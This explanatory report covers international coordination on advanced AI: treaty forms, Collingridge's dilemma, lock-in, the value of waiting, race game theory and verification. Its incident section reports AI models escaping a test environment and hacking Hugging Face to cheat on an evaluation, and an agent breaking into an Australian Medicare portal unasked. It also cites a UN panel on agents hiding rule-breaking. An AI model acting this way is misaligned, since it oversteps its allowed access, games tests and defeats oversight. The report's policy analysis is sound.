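# International coordination on advanced AI: getting states to agree before deployment becomes irreversible

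## What governments are trying to agree on

International coordination on advanced AI is the attempt by states to agree on common rules for the most capable AI systems, instead of leaving each government or company to set its own. Governments held their first summit on the safety of these systems in the United Kingdom in November 2023. Since then, states have signed declarations, set up a scientific panel and opened talks between rivals, but no treaty limits how capable an AI system anyone may build. Meanwhile, companies, ministries and armed forces have kept adopting the technology. Much of the difficulty is timing, because rules are easier to write before people depend on the technology.

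### The systems and their makers

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026, such models write software, do research mathematics and find security holes in computer systems. Developers also run them as *agents*, which carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, assessed these abilities in its *Preliminary Report* in July. According to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, the panel found that the length of the tasks agents can handle on their own doubles roughly every four to seven months, which means it grows about threefold to eightfold in a year.

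Most of the companies at the frontier are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, a release that the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* covered together with new models from SpaceXAI and Meta. By mid-September OpenAI had released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had also begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. The main competitors abroad are Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as each trying to outpace them in a race the Trump administration is keen to win. Few other countries have a developer near this level.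 The United States and China therefore have legal authority over nearly all the companies that international rules would restrain, although nearly every state has a stake in those rules.

*Deployment* means putting an AI system to real use, including use inside the company or state that built it. Internal use matters because the systems that alarmed governments in 2026 were not available to customers. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, so its maker cannot recall it after release. *Superintelligence* usually means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work, though since September 2026 the US government has also used the word for advanced AI in general.

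### Five things to agree on

"An agreement on AI" can mean at least five different things, and they ask very different amounts of the states that join.

Sharing information is the least demanding kind of agreement. Governments pool evidence about what models can do and what harm they have caused, and nobody has to change a product or open a laboratory to outsiders. The UN panel works at this level, with a mandate to inform policy but not prescribe it.

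Common tests let countries use each other's results on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wants to make a single set of global standards a theme of the United Kingdom's G20 presidency in 2027, according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). Common tests also make stricter rules possible, such as a *capability threshold*, a measured level of ability at which an agreed duty or restriction begins to apply. A threshold is of little use if the parties measure ability differently.

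An agreement on incident warnings would require a state or company to tell others when a system has caused damage or gone out of control. It has to specify who must warn whom, and how quickly. The United States and China reached a narrow deal of this kind in autumn 2026.

Limits on use forbid certain applications of a model without restricting the model itself. States have debated weapons that choose their own targets longer than any other case. Such limits are hard to enforce because the same model often serves both permitted and forbidden purposes, so a ban depends on how every user behaves. With an open-weight model, there may be no supplier able to cut off a user's access.

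Limits on development apply to building the AI system itself. States could ban models above a capability threshold, slow the pace of work, or cap *compute*, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). These limits affect what governments regard as economic and military advantage. They also depend most heavily on *verification*, the use of inspection, monitoring or technical measurement to check whether a party is complying.

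A government can accept one of these five and refuse another, so any question about whether states agree on AI needs to specify which one. In September 2026 the White House rejected any new structure of global governance for AI, but it reached the incident deal with China in the same season.

### From declaration to treaty

Governments choose the form of an agreement separately from its subject. The lightest form is a declaration, a joint text of aims or principles that governments can ignore without breaking the law. Lawyers call declarations, principles and voluntary commitments *soft law* when they carry no legal obligation. Governments that distrust one another can finish such a text quickly because it requires little of them, and for the same reason a signature is weak evidence of what the signatory will do.

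A technical network consists of specialists, usually from government testing institutes, who compare methods and run joint exercises. It can start work without a treaty and produce common tests, but it cannot make a company or a state act on the results.

A framework convention is a binding treaty that sets out general duties and leaves the detail to national law or later agreements. The UN climate convention of 1992 followed this pattern, and the first binding emission targets for industrialised countries came five years later, in the Kyoto Protocol. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024.

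The most demanding form of agreement is a treaty with specific obligations and a permanent agency that checks compliance. No such agency exists for AI, but the Chemical Weapons Convention has one, based in The Hague. States declare their chemical weapons stocks and relevant plants, and the agency's inspectors visit to inspect both.

A treaty takes effect in stages. When a government *signs* a treaty, it endorses the text and agrees not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but it is not yet bound by the terms. When the state *ratifies* the treaty, it formally consents to those terms. Ratification often requires a vote in parliament; in the United States, two thirds of the senators voting must approve. The treaty binds the states that have ratified it when it *enters into force*, normally after the number of ratifications set in the text is reached.

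These stages can take years. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, needed 65 ratifications and entered into force in April 1997. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 and requires ratification by 44 named states. The United States and China are among those that have signed but not ratified it, and thirty years later it is still not in force. If the trend the UN panel reported held for four years, the length of the tasks AI agents can handle would grow more than a hundredfold, even at the slower rate. A treaty written for the AI systems of the year it was signed would then take effect when the systems in use were very different.

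### The incidents of 2026

The UN panel presented its *Preliminary Report* in the week before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled for 6 and 7 July in Geneva. "My message to governments is simple: do not wait," Secretary-General António Guterres said at the launch, as UN News (2026) reported. He argued that the later common rules come, the less governments and the public will be able to decide. An incident relevant to his argument occurred within three weeks.

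On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and tools, disclosed a breach (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #78*). Five days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. They had left a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face to cheat on the evaluation, according to *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" (FBC News, *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform*, 2026). Anthropic announced that its models, too, had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing; the two companies' announcements came about a week apart. Both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring, Huamani reported. By September, according to Nolan, they had also taken steps to pause training, though both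 were said to be working on more powerful models.

The significance of this incident is open to argument. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave two readings in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief released on 21 September. The default reading is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practice, in which case the remedy is familiar. The more serious one is that the way developers now train agents can leave them with goals nobody gave them, and that such agents may break safety rules on purpose and hide it. Better security would then help only until agents could plan around it. The panel defined *loss of control* as a situation in which people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, named three conditions for it: a misaligned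 goal (one that differs from what the people in charge intended), the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together in a real system. Someone did stop this incident, and the panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either.

The panel also warned that a local failure could spread across national boundaries. Two days later the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed a case in which an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and taken public and non-public files. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reported that the files held aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, and that the deputy prime minister, Richard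 Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". Marles also said that nobody had asked the agent to break in, and that this was the first known time an AI agent had gained unauthorised access to the Australian government's systems.

The delay in reporting the breach angered the Australian government as much as the breach itself. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline fairly exactly from government correspondence released in November. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. (An Associated Press report in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives 18 July, probably a slip for 18 June, which was still the date in the United States.) OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of past test and training runs. OpenAI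 wrote to the Australian agency that runs the portal on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, using an address meant for tips from the public. Staff first saw the message a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after it arrived.

Both sides lost time, though OpenAI lost far more. An agreement on incident warnings would have to close these gaps by setting a deadline for the company and ensuring that a recipient is on duty when the message arrives. Albanese set up a taskforce to examine whether OpenAI had broken the law and whether existing law was adequate, and the government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. OpenAI apologised and announced its own Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

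### Warnings from inside the laboratories

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and by September the number had passed 1,300. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, meaning AI that does AI research. This request is narrower than a call to slow AI down, which is how press reports often described it. The signatories wanted the world to have the option of buying time, and wrote that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

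The subject reached a far larger public in the second week of September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of AI research there and at OpenAI. In posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, Coxon wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Two senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic backed parts of the account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that can nudge them towards better behaviour.

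Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate not based on measurement, but it is not unusual. Nolan noted that in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical answer was a 5 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of it.

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, in The Times of Israel, reported that Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly agreed. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. There is reason to be cautious about these endorsements, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations that could pass a trillion dollars, and OpenAI had started its next large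 training run two weeks earlier. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger.

Other leaders believed the executives. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they produced. He was already in contact with foreign colleagues about a response, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). When the General Assembly met later that month, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Security Council met to discuss frontier AI in the same week. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported the start of a US-China dialogue on AI on 29 September and,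 two weeks later, an accord between six AI companies and the White House.

### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Body, meeting or event |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, The Hague |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park |
| December 2023 | First UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons |
| May 2024 | US-China government talks on AI, Geneva; AI Seoul Summit |
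| September 2024 | Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI opens for signature; UN Global Digital Compact |
| November 2024 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes, San Francisco; Biden-Xi meeting, Lima |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris |
| July 2025 | China proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization |
| 26 August 2025 | General Assembly resolution on the UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue |
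| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi |
| 6–7 July 2026 | Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva |
| 16–21 July 2026 | Hugging Face and OpenAI disclose the July incident |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 12 September 2026 | Heads of the largest laboratories endorse a slower pace |
| 21 September 2026 | UN panel's brief on the July incident |
| 23 September 2026 | Security Council meeting on frontier AI; Australia discloses the Medicare breach |
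| September 2026 | US-China dialogue on AI |
| October 2026 | White House accord with six AI companies |
| 23 November 2026 | Australian government releases its correspondence on the breach |

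## Why agreement gets harder once a technology is in use

In July, António Guterres advised governments not to wait. His advice rests on an idea much older than modern AI: a society can change a technology most easily when it knows least about it. States therefore face a *sequencing problem*, because they need to agree before they rely on the technology so heavily that changing course becomes too difficult.

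### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In a technology's early years, a government can still redirect it but knows too little about the harm to justify doing so. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

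Widespread use of a technology reveals its effects but also raises the cost of changing course. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that these effects become evident only as people deploy the technology, scale it up and build it into economic and social life. By then, firms have invested in it and workers have trained on it, so they stand to lose if the government changes course.

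Collingridge used the term *control cost* for the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that turned out to be mistaken. Long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure all raise it. Competition between firms or states makes matters worse because rivals concentrate on being best at the existing approach and stop looking for others.

Collingridge thought this problem could be eased by keeping several options open, preferring technologies whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to correct, and avoiding decisions that cannot be taken in small steps. Publishing a model's weights is one such decision, because a developer either releases them or does not. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge never explained how the people affected by a technology would get a say in decisions about it. This omission is serious for AI, because most countries have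 no frontier developer of their own.

### How adoption locks in a choice

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) models how this kind of reliance builds up. Two new technologies, A and B, do the same job. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive one at a time, in random order, and each takes whichever is better for them at that moment. The crucial assumption is *increasing returns*, meaning that every adoption makes a technology more valuable to the next buyer, because its makers learn from experience or because users gain from sharing a standard.

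A buyer who naturally prefers A gets a value of *a* + *r* × (earlier adopters of A) from choosing A, and *b* + *r* × (earlier adopters of B) from choosing B. Here *a* is larger than *b*, and *r* is the value that each earlier adoption adds. This buyer chooses B instead once B's lead in adopters exceeds (*a* − *b*)/*r*. Buyers who naturally prefer B likewise choose A once A's lead is large enough.

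Suppose buyers are choosing between two technologies, where a buyer's natural preference is worth 10 points and each earlier adoption of a technology adds 1. While neither technology leads by more than 10 adoptions, buyers follow their own tastes and the lead changes at random, like the gap between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. Once one technology gets 11 ahead, which takes about 121 buyers on average, everyone chooses it and its lead only grows. Nobody can predict the winner from the buyers' preferences, and it may not be the technology that would have served them better in the long run.

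The result is *lock-in*, where past adoption makes switching or withdrawal too costly. Reversing it gets more expensive as adoption continues. Just after A takes an 11-buyer lead, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 point would win back the buyers who naturally prefer B. A hundred buyers later, the subsidy would have to exceed 101 points. Arthur concluded that "timing becomes all-important" because small taxes and subsidies have no effect after lock-in.

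*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) applies the theory to a real industry. The US Navy adopted light-water reactors early and developed them heavily for submarines. This gave light water a large head start when a civilian nuclear power market appeared, and it came to dominate although, on Cowan's account, it was the inferior technology.

Lock-in is not inevitable in Arthur's model, because two technologies can share a market if the gains from further adoption run out. The model also describes a choice between products, whereas states negotiating over AI are deciding whether to restrict one. Still, the feedback Arthur describes is visible in AI. *Two Loops*, a March 2026 paper from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, argues that cheap open models spread through Chinese factories and logistics networks, where their use generates data that improves the models. A state whose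 industry relies more on such models gives up more by accepting a limit.

Lock-in can become more likely when buyers try to foresee what others will choose, as Arthur (1989) argued in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. A government that expects others to ignore a future limit on AI has a reason to build on unrestricted models now, and doing so makes the limit less likely.

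### What waiting is worth

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines the same problem for someone who has not yet committed. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest. A government that preserves the forest today can still clear it later, but clearing it is irreversible. If better information about the forest's value is coming, keeping that choice open is worth something. Economists call the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision *quasi-option value*.

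In a hypothetical example, a state can gain 2 by deploying a new AI system now. Later it finds out whether the system is good or harmful. There is a 70 percent chance that the system is good, which brings a gain of 10, and a 30 percent chance that it is harmful. If it is harmful, the state loses 20 if it cannot withdraw the system and nothing if it can.

| Choice | Gain now | If good (70%) | If harmful (30%) | Expected value |
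|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy, with withdrawal possible | 2 | 10 | 0 | 2 + 7 + 0 = 9 |
| Deploy, with withdrawal impossible | 2 | 10 | −20 | 2 + 7 − 6 = 3 |
| Wait, then deploy only if good | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 + 7 + 0 = 7 |

The state should deploy the system if it can withdraw it later and wait if it cannot, even though the system is the same in both cases. Waiting is worth 7 and the best irreversible commitment the state can make today is worth 3, so the quasi-option value, the difference between them, is 4.

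Waiting only works if the state learns something in the meantime. If it learns nothing, it faces the same odds later, and deploying then is worth 7 − 6 = 1, less than the 3 it could have had at the start. The OECD chapter makes the same point in general terms. The need to learn before deploying is a problem for AI because, according to Collingridge, some harms appear only once a technology is in use. Testing before release can reveal some harms. For the rest, by these numbers, a trial small enough to call off is better than either full deployment or abstention.

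A rival can make waiting the worse choice. Suppose the rival deploys first, and its lead reduces a state's payoff from waiting from 7 to 2. The state then deploys because doing so yields 3. The rival reasons the same way, so both end up with 3, though each would have had 7 if both had waited.

With these numbers, trust would be enough for both states to wait. A state that is sure its rival will wait gets 7 by waiting and 3 by deploying, so neither has a reason to cheat. A state should wait even if it puts the chance of its rival waiting only slightly above 20 percent. Trust is no longer enough if the leader also gains the 5 that the other side loses. Deploying against a waiting rival is then worth 8, more than the 7 from waiting, and each state does better by deploying whatever the other does. A promise to wait would then need some means of detecting and punishing a breach. Whether trust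 is enough therefore depends largely on how much a lead in AI is worth and how long it lasts.

### What is hard to undo in 2026

Withdrawal can be more or less difficult, though the example treats it as either possible or impossible. Four things are becoming harder to undo as AI spreads: released weights, published methods, economic dependence, and armed forces' reliance on general-purpose models. They are listed roughly from hardest to easiest to undo, at least in technical terms.

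Once a model's weights are released, no one can take them back. A joint report on Chinese open-weight models by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China describes how a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Anyone can also strip out the safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of compute.

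The committees' main example is a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In September an American developer reported that this model could build complete cyber exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without human help. It did so about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. No agreement to limit such abilities can remove the copies of the Zhipu model already in circulation, though they may become less dangerous as defenders get better tools.

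Published methods cannot be recalled either, but anyone who wants to use them still needs chips, data and money, some of which governments can control. The Zhipu case is also the best 2026 evidence of how fast know-how spreads, because the company reached that level even though Mythos Preview's weights had not been released. It is hard to say how much Zhipu owed to published research. The committees attribute much of China's progress to Chinese developers who used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and reproduce their abilities. If they are right, a laboratory that keeps its methods secret can still lose its lead by selling access to its models.

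Economic dependence can be reversed, but doing so is expensive. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees opened an investigation in April into three American companies: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), drawing on the full report, describes how Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American infrastructure. An assistant built this way handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one, so a government that wanted to end the arrangement would have no contract to cancel.

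The two chairmen compare US companies' use of Chinese open-weight AI with the earlier use of equipment from Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms equipment makers. A House committee warned about the two firms in 2012, but rural carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported the warning that removing Chinese models would also take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

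That is probably too strong. The chairmen's own foreword describes replacing models as months of work, and replacing software doesn't require taking equipment down from masts. Finding every copy is likely to be harder than replacing it. The report is also a piece of advocacy, with 12 recommendations that include barring Chinese models from federal contract work, and three companies are weak evidence about the whole economy. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that adoption of open models is inherently hard to measure, which is why better figures are scarce. It also says these models spread because users found them free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough.

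The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argued in June that wide adoption of Chinese systems gives Beijing leverage. Beijing may gain leverage from future versions, which it could withhold, but it gains less from models that companies already run on their own machines, because those keep working whatever Beijing decides.

The evidence is thinnest for armed forces, partly because governments keep it secret. Outside battlefield autonomy, the clearest public evidence dates from February 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models immediately but gave the Defense Department and similar agencies six months to phase them out. The six months were planned rather than observed, but they suggest that a military can change suppliers fairly quickly. They don't show whether a military would give up such models altogether while a rival kept them. Military use is technically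 the easiest of the four to undo, because a government can order its own forces to stop, but it may be the hardest politically.

### Treaty time and AI time

Negotiators are slow by comparison. The table shows how long four treaties took to negotiate and then to enter into force. The last column describes the state of AI that same total time before December 2026. The count starts in 1995 for the Kyoto Protocol, when governments decided to negotiate, and in 1980 for the Chemical Weapons Convention, when they set up a working group.

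| Treaty | Negotiation | Wait for entry into force | AI the same total time ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 9 months | 16 months | November 2024: OpenAI's first reasoning model is two months old |
| UN climate convention | 15 months | 22 months | November 2023: GPT-4 leads the field; first AI safety summit |
| Kyoto Protocol | 2 years 8 months | 7 years 2 months | February 2017: four months before the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models |
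| Chemical Weapons Convention | 12 years 6 months | 4 years 7 months | November 2009: three years before AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the current wave of AI |

Even the fastest of these treaties took about two years, and its negotiators had the advantage that a small number of companies made most of the ozone-destroying chemicals and substitutes were within reach. Frontier AI also comes from a small number of companies, but it has no obvious substitute that would let them keep their business while giving up the dangerous product.

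### The case that there is time to adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think the hurry is mistaken. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), their essay, compares AI with electricity and the internet and predicts that its transformative effects will take decades. They divide the process into inventing new methods, making products, and adoption by people and organisations, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. Jotwell, a site where law scholars review new work, illustrates the stages with law firms. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and getting firms to use the tool throughout their work is diffusion, the last and slowest stage.

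If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments can respond to AI's effects as they appear. They advise reducing uncertainty and building resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover. They warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Some observers think adoption still looks ordinary. In a November talk to historians, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Lee Vinsel (2026) said people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

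In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a later keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens objects that impacts may well arrive gradually at first, but that this does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies.

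The argument from slow diffusion is strongest for economic dependence. If firms take years to reorganise around AI, governments have years to write rules for its use. The argument is much weaker for released weights, because a single upload is enough to make the release irreversible. It also doesn't cover the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test. The speed of diffusion determines when AI affects the economy, but a choice about AI can become irreversible well before then.

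Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that early rules may target the wrong harms is harder to answer. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their follow-up essay, notes that AI companions and "AI psychosis", a name for some of the harm that flattering chatbots do, took most observers by surprise, while the AI manipulation of elections that many had predicted as imminent had not materialised. A treaty written in 2023 could easily have covered elections and left out companions. Treaties are also hard to change, because governments build agencies and laws around the text and amending it usually requires another round of ratification.

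### Rules that can change

A treaty can allow for this ignorance, for example by attaching duties to capability thresholds. States then agree on the duties before anyone has a product to defend, and the rule imposes little burden if no model ever reaches the threshold. A threshold set in training compute would be easier to measure, but compute is only an indirect guide to what a model can do.

Rules can also be stricter for more capable systems. China appears to be moving toward such rules at home. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, found officials converging on a scheme in which developers could release basic capabilities freely, frontier capabilities would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside the country. This is national policy and would not limit what China itself deploys, but it suggests that a government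 with a strong interest in open weights accepts that some releases are too risky.

States can reach agreement in stages, adopting a framework convention first and protocols later. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, adopted in March 1985, set no limits on any chemical. The Montreal Protocol added binding cuts two and a half years later, when the evidence of damage was stronger. The climate convention fared much worse. The Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never ratified, entered into force nearly 13 years after the convention was adopted.

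The Montreal Protocol also has a faster way to tighten its rules. If the parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can deepen the cuts in chemicals the protocol already covers. The change binds every party six months after formal notice, without new ratification. A similar clause in an AI treaty would let states lower a capability threshold in months, if they were willing to be bound by votes they might lose.

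## Secrecy, unequal advantage and mistrust between rivals

A rule that tightens limits by vote is useful only to states that already have a treaty. Two rivals can fail to reach a treaty even when both would be better off with it, as a small payoff table can show.

### A deal both sides would prefer

Suppose two states each decide whether to hold back on frontier AI or race. Each number is the hypothetical value of an outcome to the state choosing between the rows. Its rival faces the same choice with the same numbers.

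| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Each state gets a payoff of 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. Whether they manage to hold back depends on what a state gets by racing while the other holds back.

If racing alone is worth 3 to a state, compared with 4 when both hold back, 2 when both race and 0 when it holds back alone, neither state wants to exploit the other's restraint. Only fear that the rival will race can stop a state from holding back. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore worthwhile when *p* is at least two-thirds. Two governments that each put the chance at 60 percent will both race, although each would have held back if it had trusted the other slightly more.

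If racing alone is worth 5, racing is worth 2 + 3*p* and restraint is worth 4*p*, where *p* is the probability that the rival holds back. Racing is worth more at any probability, so a state does better by racing even when it is certain that its rival will hold back. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, and reassurance doesn't help because the state would race anyway.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race between states as a prisoner's dilemma. It models a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always loses ground. The formula has no term for an AI disaster that would hurt both sides.

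*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race to superintelligence that carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. A catastrophe may harm a state more than winning would benefit it. If national leaders expect little harm and the two states are nearly level, both race. If they expect greater harm, both states prefer a joint pause but fear pausing alone, as in the table when the payoff for racing alone is 3. If they expect very great harm, each state pauses whatever the other does. When the states are unequal, the one ahead may pause out of caution while the other races to overtake it.

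Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the result is conditional on what leaders believe. The paper's evidence that fear of AI is rising is mostly open letters, expert statements and opinion polls, which are a poor guide to the beliefs of the few people who would decide. President Trump, for one, dismissed the September warnings as exaggerated.

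### Private information and the commitment problem

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when fighting destroys things they could have divided. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. The stronger has a 60 percent chance of winning it in a war, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 50 on average to the stronger state and 30 to the weaker, so both would prefer any split that gives the stronger between 50 and 70. Fearon argued that rational states can miss such a bargain for two main reasons.

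One problem is *private information*. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reasons to misrepresent them. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of Nikita Khrushchev, who declared in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He wanted to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force already believed something similar, and the Americans responded by building missiles as fast as they could. When they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

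States can easily hide their strength in AI as well as exaggerate it. A developer may run its best model only on its own machines, so a government can't prove that it has no model above an agreed capability threshold by pointing to the models on sale.

Fearon's other reason is the *commitment problem*, in which a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once its incentives or power have changed. Suppose both states in the example know that the stronger one's chance of winning will rise from 60 to 85 percent next year. It will then refuse any share below 75, because it could get that much by fighting. The weaker state can therefore expect at most 25 next year, while fighting today is worth 30, so it fights, even though both states would have preferred a lasting 60–40 split. The stronger state may offer that split sincerely, but it cannot bind its government next year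 to honor it.

A country that leads in AI is in a similar position if its lead may grow during the talks, for instance because its models speed up its own research. The laggard has reason to suspect that the leader is negotiating to gain time. Instead of making a deal, the laggard could turn to sabotage, theft of model weights, an all-out race or war. The leader worries that a pause will let the laggard catch up and then walk away. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both of Fearon's problems, especially the second, create a significant risk of a pre-emptive attack as one state nears superintelligence. But the rival would have to see the breakthrough coming and believe that it would be decisive, and neither is certain. Compensating the weaker side may help. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which a leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that gives up one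 kind of technology.

### A ban without inspection

Verification can deter cheating by lowering its expected value. Suppose racing alone is worth 5, but with probability *d* the other side catches the cheating in time and races too, which leaves both with 2. The expected value of cheating is then 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 5 − 3*d*. Restraint is worth 4, so it holds when *d* is at least one-third, even if inspectors fail to catch the other two-thirds of violations in time.

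Inspection also protects the state that keeps its word. If *d* is two-thirds, racing alone is worth 3, as in the milder version of the table. But a state needs only 40 percent confidence in its rival, down from 67 percent, because it will usually discover a breach in time to respond.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when *d* is close to zero. The convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

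The Soviet Union joined the treaty and expanded its secret weapons programme at about the same time. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, which was disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the programme also used closed cities, which most maps omitted and ordinary Soviet citizens could not enter. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. (Emery-Xu and colleagues date the accident to 1982, probably by mistake, and put the deaths above 100.) Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and no Russian president admitted that the military was responsible until 1992.

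The lack of inspection also hurt the side that had stopped. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, but Soviet officials reportedly assumed that it continued in secret, and the United States had no accepted way to prove otherwise. Soviet biologists later said they put progress ahead of safety partly because they feared the Americans would catch up.

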